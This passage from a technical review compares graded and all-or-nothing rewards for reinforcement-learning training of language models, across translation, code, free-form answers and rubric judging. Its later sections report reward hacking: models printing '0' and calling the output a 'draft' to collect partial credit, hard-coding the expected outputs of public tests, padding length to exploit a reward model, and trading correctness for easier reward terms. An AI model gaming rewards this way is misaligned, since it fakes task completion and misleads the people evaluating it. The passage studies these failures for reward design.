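As a reward, BLEU nearly matched the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B and slightly outperformed it on Llama. It also beat supervised training on both Qwen models. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama model had already gone through supervised training on 50,000 prompts, without which it could barely hold a conversation.

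These results are surprising, given how easily BLEU misjudges a single sentence. One reason BLEU still works is that GRPO only needs the reward to compare responses to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues tested how well BLEU does this on pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared. With five reference answers written by strong models, BLEU scored the preferred response higher 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. In one pair about the world's population in 2000, the response with the correct figure of 6.1 billion scored higher partly because that figure appeared in the reference. Over a long answer, many such matches can outweigh a few accidental ones.

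But BLEU depends heavily on the reference. When the only reference came from a model with half a billion parameters, BLEU's agreement with people fell to 60.9%, below that of the length rule. It also agreed poorly with people on maths, where equivalent expressions can look different. Chang and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because BLEU worked well on them. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written each one. One found the BLEU model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

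For translation between Tibetan and Chinese, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that adding BLEU to the reward made the results worse. The paper's explanation is that BLEU pushes the model towards particular words and discourages other good translations. The best reward combined a measure of similarity in meaning with a check that the output was in the right language. But the evaluation also measured similarity in meaning, which gave this reward an advantage.

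### Paying for each test passed

Programming competition problems come with tests, so training can reward a program directly for passing them. The obvious graded reward is the pass rate, the fraction of tests passed. The Nemotron-Cascade developers instead rewarded a program only if it passed every test, although they used a similarity-based reward for bug fixes.

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in four pairs of training runs. They used three models under GRPO and repeated the comparison with one of them under RLOO. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The training set had 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, and the test set had 403 others. The researchers kept all other settings fixed and used no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

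| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all tests | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but the strict reward caught up. By the end of training, single-attempt accuracy was about the same with both rewards in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which used Qwen3-4B, it was 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward. Pass@16 was about 2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons.

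The difference in pass@16 is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The researchers drew 16 programs per problem, so pass@16 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once, and two points correspond to about eight problems. Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model solved 15 test problems only after training with the strict reward and 8 only after training with the pass rate. The four results all point the same way, which makes chance less likely, but they share test problems and so are not fully independent.

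The DeepSeek model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. On the training set, the two versions agreed on 97% of problems. Both solved 2,650 and neither solved 774. Only the pass-rate model solved 45, and only the strict-reward model solved 52. This suggests that partial credit did little to help the model learn problems that were too hard for the strict reward.

### Why the extra signal did not help

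Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass either all the tests or none, which would make the pass rate almost a strict reward in practice. Among groups with at least two different pass rates, 77.5% had three or more, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

They then examined whether the updates moved the model towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and found problems for which all 16 rollouts failed at least one test. These are the groups where partial credit should help most, because the strict reward gives no update at all. For 392 of these problems, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a program that passed every test. The researchers applied one small GRPO update from the group's pass rates and measured

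change = log π_after(correct program) − log π_before(correct program)

A positive change means the update made the correct program more likely. The changes clustered close to zero, but they became clearly more positive when the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group.

Updates from individual programs help explain this. In 20 randomly chosen groups, Li and colleagues applied the update from one program at a time. In many groups, some updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled out.

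The probe has some limits. The added program was a rewrite of the one whose probability the researchers measured, so a positive change was almost guaranteed. A problem also has many correct programs, and an update could favour one that the probe didn't measure. Tiny changes could also add up over hundreds of steps. The faster early learning under GRPO suggests that partial credit helped a little at first.

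Li and colleagues next looked at which kinds of failed program had higher pass rates. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one and classify the reason for its failure. Some programs used essentially the right approach and needed a small fix. Others were unproductive because they used the wrong algorithm, relied on shortcuts that happened to satisfy many tests, or were far too slow.

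In one problem, a program must output a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers in the original grid, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied everything into one enormous integer and divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time when the numbers became too large. Another program failed more tests because of a logical error, but it was closer to the correct solution. The pass-rate reward made the first program more likely and the second less likely.

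Of the 392 problems, 318 had both fixable and unproductive programs in the same group. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best unproductive program had a higher pass rate than the best fixable one, so the pass rate is often a misleading guide to which programs are fixable. Li and colleagues also found conflicting updates in 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), meaning that at least one unproductive program had a positive advantage and at least one fixable program had a negative one.

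The ranking errors are better established than the conflicts. When the researchers varied the instructions and tried GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of ranking errors stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share of problems with conflicting updates fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4. A group of 16 programs also counts as conflicting if it has just one badly placed program of each kind, so that share is a poor measure of how much of the update is wasted.

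### Changing the weights or the schedule

Giving hard tests more weight could correct a pass-rate reward that gives too much credit for easy ones. Li and colleagues sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard, based on how often three models passed them, and gave the harder ones more weight. With this reward, the DeepSeek model trained under GRPO scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, both slightly lower than with the plain pass rate.

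They also trained with the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps, when successes are scarcest, and the strict reward for the remaining 512. This reached 40.6% and 57.8%, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% for the strict reward throughout. Switching rewards removed the loss on pass@16, but the faster start brought no lasting benefit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different weighting in *Beyond Binary*. They argue that the main problem is the number of easy tests. A test counts as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a set of competition problems, over 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B.

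Suppose a problem has 95 easy tests and 5 hard ones. Program A passes all the easy tests and none of the hard ones, so its pass rate is 0.95. Program B passes all the hard tests but fails 10 easy ones because of a small mistake, so its pass rate is 0.90. If the reward is the raw pass rate, A earns more than B, although B has solved the difficult part.

Their method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. In the example, each easy test would count for about 1/95 and each hard one for 1/5. Program A would score 1 and program B 85/95 + 1 = 1.89. VeRPO also gives extra weight to tests that few programs pass, and adds a separate reward for passing every test.

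The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on TACO problems, giving it up to four attempts at each one and showing it the results of the previous attempts. Their reward for passing every test was slightly lower when the model needed more attempts. The table shows pass@1 on three of their benchmarks:

| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed (standard GRPO) | 43.3% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
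| All tests passed, less for extra attempts | 44.3% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| Raw pass rate | 43.5% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| More weight for hard tests | 41.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| VeRPO weights | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Raw pass rate and all tests passed | 44.3% | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| VeRPO weights and all tests passed | 45.7% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

The raw pass rate again failed to beat the strict reward overall, this time without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Giving hard tests more weight, without correcting for the number of easy ones, produced mixed results. This weighting resembles the one Li and colleagues tried. Their difficulty labels also depended on a test's rank within its problem, so a test that most programs passed could still count as hard if the problem's other tests were even easier.

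The full VeRPO reward did best on every benchmark. Part of its lead over standard GRPO came from giving less reward for extra attempts, which alone raised the Codeforces score by 3.1 points. The weighted partial credit added another 5.8. With only one attempt per problem, VeRPO's advantage averaged 1.3 points over six benchmarks, compared with 3.1 with several attempts. Li and colleagues gave their models one attempt, so even a better weighting might have made little difference in their experiments.

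Wang and colleagues also found that the rewards were all equal in 60% to 70% of groups with the strict reward, but in less than 25% with VeRPO for most of training. Using the raw pass rate also greatly reduced the number of such groups but did not improve accuracy, so having a signal in more groups was not enough to improve it.

### Why patch similarity helped and pass rates did not

The patch and pass-rate experiments differ most obviously in how often the models received the strict reward. A developer's patch is one of a huge number of possible texts, so a group of 16 rollouts would rarely contain an exact match. In the pass-rate study, any program that passed the tests counted, and the models could already write many such programs. By the end of training, the DeepSeek model with the strict reward could solve 77% of its training problems at least once. Clay and colleagues saw a similar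 pattern with their film quotation. Rewarding edit distance helped some models that rarely produced the quotation but held back one that had already learned it.

The strict rewards also differed in how well they measured success. Exact textual matching rejects nearly all working patches, so the similarity reward gave some credit to correct patches that exact matching missed. Passing every test is much closer to what the developer wants, if the tests are thorough, and partial credit for passing some tests can only go to programs that fail others.

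But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues examined only groups with no successes, and even there the pass rate barely moved the model towards a correct program. This is probably because the two graded rewards contain different information. Patch similarity measures how closely the output matches a known solution, so a model that keeps increasing it will eventually reproduce that solution. The pass rate doesn't indicate how to write a correct program. A model can raise it to 0.84 with a brute-force method and then have to abandon that method to improve further.

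None of these experiments separates the effect of rare successes from the effect of having a reference solution. To do that, researchers would need to train the same model on the same bugs separately with patch similarity, the pass rate and the all-tests reward, and include bugs that the model almost never fixes at the start of training.

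## Closeness scored by a language model

Many questions, such as whether quantum physics is deterministic, have free-form answers, and no formula measures how far such an answer is from the reference. A language model can supply the score instead. The score can be the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer, or a grade that another model, called a judge, gives the response.

### The probability of the reference answer

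Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree, which ignores the model's own answer. The model writes its reasoning *z* for a question *x*. The program then appends the reference answer *y\** and reads off the probability that the model would have written it:

reward = π(y\* | x, z)

Suppose the reference answer has probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0 after four different pieces of reasoning. An exact-match reward would depend on one answer sampled after each. About 62% of the time, all four answers would be wrong and there would be no update. VeriFree uses these probabilities as rewards, so it always distinguishes between the four pieces of reasoning, with RLOO advantages of 0.26, −0.01, −0.11 and −0.14.

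If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree has the same expected reward as exact match. Under exact match, an answer sampled after the reasoning *z* gets a reward of 1 with probability π(y\* | x, z) and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is that probability. VeriFree uses this probability as the reward, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of its gradient is never higher than with exact match.

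Because the reward depends on the model's weights, its gradient has two parts:

reward × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y\* | x, z)]

The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The second raises the probability of the reference answer after that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier methods that give the second part a fixed weight of 1. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, those methods still train the model to write 6 after that reasoning. VeriFree gives the second part very little weight in this case, because 6 is unlikely after such reasoning.

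Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They compared VeriFree with a reward from a learned verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that decides whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. The 4-billion model scored 63.5% and 63.0%, and the 8-billion model scored 67.2% and 65.9%.

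The training set contained only reference answers shorter than seven tokens, which suits the method. A long answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any particular wording is low even after perfect reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that VeriFree avoids the problem of a learned verifier accepting wrong answers, but it again rejects some correct answers, as exact match does. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a maths training set, the results improved only slightly.

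*RLPR* (2025) reduces this sensitivity to wording by averaging the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. Suppose the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, because the model would have used a synonym for the last one. Their product is 0.00008, or 0.04 after taking the cube root to correct for length, while their average is 0.60. Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR's reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for a rule-based one.

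### Conditional Expectation Reward

Xiao and colleagues score the answer that the model actually gave. Their Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) is the average probability of the reference answer after the solutions that could have produced the model's answer. For an answer *a* and a reference *a\**, they estimate it as

CER(a) = Σ π(a | s_j) π(a\* | s_j) / Σ π(a | s_j)

Both sums run over *M* solutions sampled for the same question. The rollouts in the group can serve as these solutions, so the method needs no extra sampling, but the model must compute the probability of each distinct answer after each solution.

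One training question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, while 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues say that 13 scored well because it is numerically close to 14, but the scoring formula has no term for numerical distance. A more likely reason is that the two answers come from similar solutions. The multiples run from 63 to 973 in steps of 70, and (973 − 63)/70 is 13, so a solver who forgets to add 1 for the first multiple gets 13.

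An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose the model has three equally likely solutions to this question, and each leads to the following answers:

| Answer | After solution 1 | After solution 2 | After solution 3 | Overall probability | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (correct) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.30 |
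| 94 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

The answer 13 earns 0.3 because only solution 2 can produce it, and the correct answer, 14, has a probability of 0.3 after that solution. The answer 15 earns more than 14 because it comes only from the best solution, while 14 sometimes comes from a worse one. Xiao and colleagues prove that the correct answer never earns less than the average reward, but a wrong answer can still earn more than the correct one.

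### Equal value, different gradient

Xiao and colleagues also prove that the expected CER equals the exact-match success rate. To see why, write P(a) for the overall probability of an answer and P(s | a) for the probability that it came from solution *s*. The expected reward is

Σ_a P(a) × CER(a) = Σ_a Σ_s P(a) P(s | a) π(a\* | s) = Σ_s P(s) π(a\* | s) = P(a\*)

The second step works because summing P(a) P(s | a) over all answers gives P(s), the overall probability of the solution. In the example, 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.033 × 0.90 + 0.233 × 0.30 comes to 0.40, the probability of answering 14.

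CER may still train the model differently from exact match. CER depends on the policy, so the full gradient of its expected value includes a term for how the reward changes with the weights. Xiao and colleagues drop this term by treating the reward as a constant during each update, for stability. VeriFree keeps the corresponding term.

The difference is largest when the model has only one way of solving a question. Suppose that after this solution it gives the correct answer, 14, with probability 0.4 and 13 with probability 0.6. Both answers have a CER of 0.4. The expected reward equals the success rate, as the theorem requires, but every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. Exact match would make 14 more likely. CER can therefore teach the model which solutions to prefer, but it doesn't reliably teach it which answer to give after a particular solution. In the table above, the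 CER update makes 15 slightly more likely relative to 14 after solution 1.

Dropping the term may also explain why CER is useful for free-form answers. If the reference is "No", the exact-match success rate counts only the string "No", and the expected CER equals that rate. Following the full gradient would therefore, on average, move the model away from correct paraphrases, as exact match does. When the reward is treated as a constant, a paraphrase can become more likely if it comes from the same solutions as "No". For the question about quantum physics, Xiao and colleagues show 16 rollouts with ten different wordings, all of which were correct and earned a positive reward.

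But CER measures which answers the model might give after the same reasoning, and these may not be close to correct. If the correct answer were "No" and every solution left the model 60% likely to answer "No" and 40% likely to answer "Yes", both answers would earn 0.6, even though they are opposites.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using RLOO, on either general questions or maths problems. The table shows average accuracy over the same four maths benchmarks and two general ones:

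| Reward | General questions, 4B | General questions, 8B | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.8% | 38.9% | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| Exact match of strings | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Rule-based equivalence check | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Learned verifier | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| CER | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
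| Average of CER and rules | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

CER beat string matching by 6 to 7 points after maths training, but the rule-based check, which gives only 0 or 1, did just as well. The gain seems to come from accepting equivalent answers, with little or none from partial credit. On general questions, where rules are less complete, CER beat both the rules and the learned verifier, but by 1.1 points at most.

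VeriFree did worse than the learned verifier in all four columns, but Zhou and colleagues found it about equal or better. They used only short reference answers, which might explain some of the difference.

CER's advantage also depends on how many solutions the sums include. With one solution, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.4%, about the same as with string matching. It scored 47.7% with two and 48.7% with all 16. Training took 47, 52 and 67 hours respectively, compared with 45 hours for string matching and 58 for the learned verifier.

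### Predicting the next word after reasoning

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), a 2025 method, applies exact match to next-token prediction. The model reasons about a passage, predicts the next token, and earns a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text. But the text contains only one of the possible continuations. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and medical staff. The passage stops at "Mary is a", and the next word is "nurse". "Doctor" would also fit, but the model would earn nothing for predicting it.

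With BOW, the model writes a description of the words that could plausibly come next in a passage. A second model with fixed weights, the scorer, reads the description but not the passage, and the reward is the probability the scorer assigns to the actual next token. If that token is "nurse", a description that narrows the options to hospital jobs can earn partial credit without naming the word.

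This reward is graded, but like exact match, it favours betting on the single most likely word. Suppose the next word is "nurse" with probability 0.4, "doctor" with 0.3 and "surgeon" with 0.3. A description that leads the scorer to exactly these probabilities gets an average reward of 0.34, while one that makes the scorer certain of "nurse" gets 0.40. Shen and colleagues saw some descriptions shrink to a few candidate words during training. Their full method, BOW-Reg, therefore subtracts a penalty when the scorer's predictions from the description differ from its predictions from the original passage.

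Another method, Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective (RLP), rewards information gain:

log p(next token | passage, reasoning) − log p(next token | passage)

The reward is 0.41 if the reasoning raises the probability of "nurse" from 0.4 to 0.6, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 0.2. The logarithm makes this a proper scoring rule, so reasoning earns the highest average reward when it leads to the true probabilities of all the words.

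Shen and colleagues compared BOW with simplified versions of RPT and RLP, using GRPO and about 45,000 positions in narrative texts. They measured average accuracy on ten reasoning benchmarks. They also asked the models for simple definitions of words with several meanings and counted how often a model gave only one meaning.

| Reward | Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | Only one meaning, Qwen | Only one meaning, Llama |
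|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.7% | 67.1% | 48.2% | 28.2% |
| Exact token match (as in RPT) | 66.4% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 25.0% |
| Information gain (as in RLP) | 69.6% | 66.9% | 61.1% | 28.2% |
| BOW without the penalty | 69.7% | 68.2% | 44.4% | 8.6% |
| BOW-Reg | 70.8% | 67.4% | 31.9% | 7.4% |

Exact token match reduced reasoning accuracy on both models, while BOW kept it level or raised it slightly. BOW-Reg was the least likely to settle on one meaning. Information gain made the Qwen model more likely to give a single meaning, although in theory it should favour a spread of possibilities.

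BOW's advantage did not clearly carry over to predicting words. On five benchmarks recast as a choice between possible next words, the Qwen model averaged 78.6% with exact token match and 77.7% with BOW-Reg, while the Llama model averaged 75.3% and 76.6%.

BOW also changes what the model writes and what information the scorer receives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a graded reward. Another test suggests that the graded reward was not the main benefit. Shen and colleagues normally flatten the scorer's probabilities before computing the reward. When they flattened them less, which brings the reward closer to all or nothing, average reasoning accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

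### Judges that return a score

A judge can compare the response with the reference answer and return either a verdict or a score. Su and colleagues tried both with the same two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its verdicts. The binary reward is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, and the soft reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "1". They used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 30,000 questions, either school maths or college questions from many subjects.

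| Judge and algorithm | Maths, binary | Maths, soft | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, REINFORCE | 62.7% | 62.3% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| 72B, REINFORCE++ | 61.6% | 61.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| 72B, RLOO | 61.6% | 62.4% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| 7B, REINFORCE | 62.5% | 62.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| 7B, REINFORCE++ | 62.0% | 61.3% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| 7B, RLOO | 63.0% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 30.0% |

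On maths questions, the type of reward made little difference. Su and colleagues suggest that the judges' verdicts there had near-total confidence, which would make the two rewards nearly identical. On the broader questions, the soft reward raised scores by 2 to 4 points with REINFORCE and RLOO, but did not help with REINFORCE++, another variant of the same basic algorithm.

The larger judge also scored the final test, so part of a policy's gain could have come from learning what this judge accepts. However, the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of GPT-4o.

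A graded reward did harm when it measured closeness poorly. Su and colleagues also tried Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the answer and the reference share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. This reward did worse than a simple rule that checked whether the reference appeared in the response, under every algorithm and on both sets of questions. With REINFORCE, the maths score fell to 41.7%, below the starting model's 43.4%.

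Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, found the opposite with a model that reasons about images. Their judge assesses whether the reasoning is logical, is factually grounded, and supports the answer. Yes-or-no judgments led to higher accuracy than continuous scores from 0 to 1 on all three benchmarks they tested: 49.6% instead of 47.5% on MathVision, 63.8% instead of 59.4% on LogicVista, and 66.1% instead of 62.8% on MMMU. The reward averages the three judgments, so it can still be 1/3 or 2/3. The experiment therefore supports coarse scores over fine ones, but does not show that an all-or-nothing reward is best.

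### How noise in a score reaches the update

Shu and colleagues argue that a judge cannot reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, so fine-grained scores add noise. Suppose a judge gives four equally good responses scores of 0.78, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.75. Because GRPO magnifies small differences, the advantages are 0.37, −1.10, 1.46 and −0.73, and the direction of the update is random. A judge that only passed or failed each response would probably pass all four, and there would be no update.

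Yes-or-no judgments are also noisy when a response is close to the judge's threshold. If a judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.6, a sampled verdict is "correct" 60% of the time, and the resulting 0-or-1 score has a standard deviation of 0.49. Using the probability itself as the score gives 0.6 every time. VeriFree reduces variance in the same way, by replacing a random outcome with its probability.

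This may explain why the two studies disagree. Su and colleagues' soft score is the probability the judge assigns to a simple verdict, so it removes sampling noise. Shu and colleagues' continuous score required the judge to make distinctions it could not make consistently. Neither study tested this explanation, and their tasks and models also differed.

A finer-grained score can also be easier to exploit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot with a reward model that estimated the probability that a response was better than a fixed reference response. The reward model gave much higher scores to long responses, and the policy learned to write increasingly long ones. Using a reward of 1 when the model rated the response above the reference, and 0 otherwise, delayed this exploitation compared with using the probability itself. One plausible reason is that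 extra length adds no reward once a response is rated above the reference, whereas a continuous score keeps rising.

### Scoring a translation by solving the problem

Some graded scores fail because they measure similarity when the task depends on one detail. In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate English maths problems into five other languages. COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, gave 0.872 to a translation that turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral" and 0.831 to the correct one. The mistranslation removes a condition needed to solve the problem.

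Liu and colleagues therefore reward a translation if the model can still solve the problem. The model attempts the translated problem several times, reasoning in English, and the translation earns 1 if at least one answer is correct. A graded alternative is the share of correct answers, but that share also depends on luck and on how hard the problem is. If the model solves a faithfully translated problem half the time, its share of correct answers over eight attempts has a standard deviation of 0.18, while the binary reward is 1 in 99.6% of cases. But a bad translation also earns 1 if a single attempt reaches the right number by chance.

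The accuracy of this reward also depends on which problems the model translates, because even a perfect translation earns 0 if the model cannot solve the English original. Without any selection, 31.3% of correct translations earned nothing. When Liu and colleagues used only problems that the model could reliably solve in English, this fell to 5.2%, and the share of wrong translations that earned a reward fell from 5.3% to 2.2%. With the method's other main component removed, this selection raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on maths problems in the five languages from 44.1% to 45.8%. The full method reached 47.4%.

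### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause and saying when to see a doctor. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. The total is graded, but the judge makes only yes-or-no decisions, as in SAIL-RL.

A judge's errors on different criteria tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel in the total as much as independent errors would. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak judge, compared with a panel of stronger models, wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. For science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Using several judges may not help much, because their mistakes overlap. In another study in the survey, nine leading models provided only about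 as much information as two independent judges.

The errors can also grow during training. Under the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. The share showed no such trend under a strong judge.

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, policies scored 35.9 when trained with rubrics written with reference answers and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. Incomplete rubrics reduced performance gradually, whereas reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9. In the experiment with the strong medical judge, other judges that compared whole responses without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

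## When near misses pay too well, and how rewards are designed to prevent it

A graded reward can favour a policy that is never right. Suppose one policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and earns nothing on its other attempts, while a second policy always gives a near miss worth 0.5 under the graded reward. The first policy averages 0.4 under either reward, while the second averages 0 under exact match and 0.5 under the graded reward. The graded reward favours the first policy only if a near miss is worth less than 0.4.

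The conflict disappears if the model can learn to answer correctly every time. A policy's expected reward is an average over its answers, so if only correct answers earn the maximum, only a policy that is always correct can reach it. The exact-match and graded rewards then have the same best policy. Their best policies can differ when the model can't always be correct, either because the prompt doesn't determine the answer or because the problem is too hard. Even when the model can learn to always be correct, training can stall at a near miss, such as the brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests.

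Suppose a real attempt earns 1 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, while a safe near miss always earns *c*. The near miss earns more on average whenever *c* is greater than *p*. A credit of 0.2 is therefore harmless on a question the model solves 60% of the time, but too high on one it solves 5% of the time. This makes partial credit hard to set, because it is most useful on the questions with the lowest success rates.

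### How GRPO magnifies a small credit

Lowering *c* below *p* fixes the expected reward, but it may not fix training with GRPO. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often on a hard problem. The safe strategy always earns 0.05. The risky strategy succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise earns 0, so it earns twice as much on average. The table shows what happens in a group of eight rollouts, with four from each strategy.

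| Successes in the group | Probability | Average GRPO advantage, risky | Average GRPO advantage, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.4% | 0.76 | −0.76 |

Averaged over all groups, the risky strategy has an advantage of −0.54 and the safe one has 0.54, so GRPO makes the safe strategy more likely even though its expected reward is lower. In groups with no successes, dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward difference of 0.05 into a full-sized update, as it did with Wang's small prediction reward in the simulated household. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives the risky strategy an average advantage of 0.029 and the safe one −0.029, in line with their expected rewards.

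### Programs that only print "0"

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) saw a model learn to collect partial credit without trying to solve the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a language with relatively little training data, using 5,369 problems from the competition site Codeforces. The normal reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In two further runs, a program earned 0.2 if it finished without an error but gave a wrong output. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt, without partial credit.

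| Training reward | Held-out Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit only | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With partial credit, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With partial credit, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions. In the outputs the researchers inspected, the model often generated text calling its answer a "draft", followed by a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing a fixed string like "0".

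A program that prints "0" almost always earns 0.2, which can be more than a real attempt earns on average. If a real attempt succeeds with probability *p* and crashes or runs out of time with probability *e*, its average reward is *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p* − *e*). This is more than 0.2 only if *e* is less than 4*p*. A model that solves 5% of problems and crashes on 30% would earn an average of 0.18 by trying and 0.20 by printing "0".

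The algorithm probably made this worse, because Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used GRPO with division by the standard deviation and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The drop on Codeforces is large, although that test set has only 105 problems. The LiveCodeBench result is less clear, because two other runs with full credit only scored 19.9% and 21.6%, which overlaps with the scores of the partial-credit runs. The researchers made these two runs while choosing their settings and may have used an earlier version of the training data.

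Running without an error is also a very weak sign that a program is close to correct, because even a program unrelated to the problem can do it. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs for passing the public tests, the sample cases shown with a problem. These tests seem more closely tied to the problem, but the model learned to write their expected outputs directly into its programs. The researchers dropped both kinds of partial credit.

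### A steady reward while accuracy falls

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a subtler failure in a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search tool. Verma trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. The training score stayed at about 0.50 while average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% around step 500 to 19.9% around step 1,000. At about step 1,302, the responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

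Part of the reward was word-overlap F1, so a small improvement in near misses is enough to offset the fall in exact answers from 26.8% to 19.9%. If the reward were F1 alone, measured on the same questions, the average F1 of the inexact answers would need to rise only from 0.32 to 0.38 to keep the overall average at 0.50.

However, the actual reward also included credit for grounding (how well the retrieved passages supported the answer) and penalties for tool use, repeated searches and invalid tool calls. Verma blames the F1 reward in one chapter and the sum of all five terms in another. In the second account, the model traded correctness for gains on the easier terms, because each term counted toward the reward whether or not the answer was right. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In a later run with F1 alone, the model made too many tool calls and training collapsed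 by about step 600, so the additional terms can't explain every collapse.

The measurements are also uncertain. Some of Verma's evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. Two later evaluations of the project's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not explained this difference, which is slightly larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%.

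### Extra rewards that preserve the best policy

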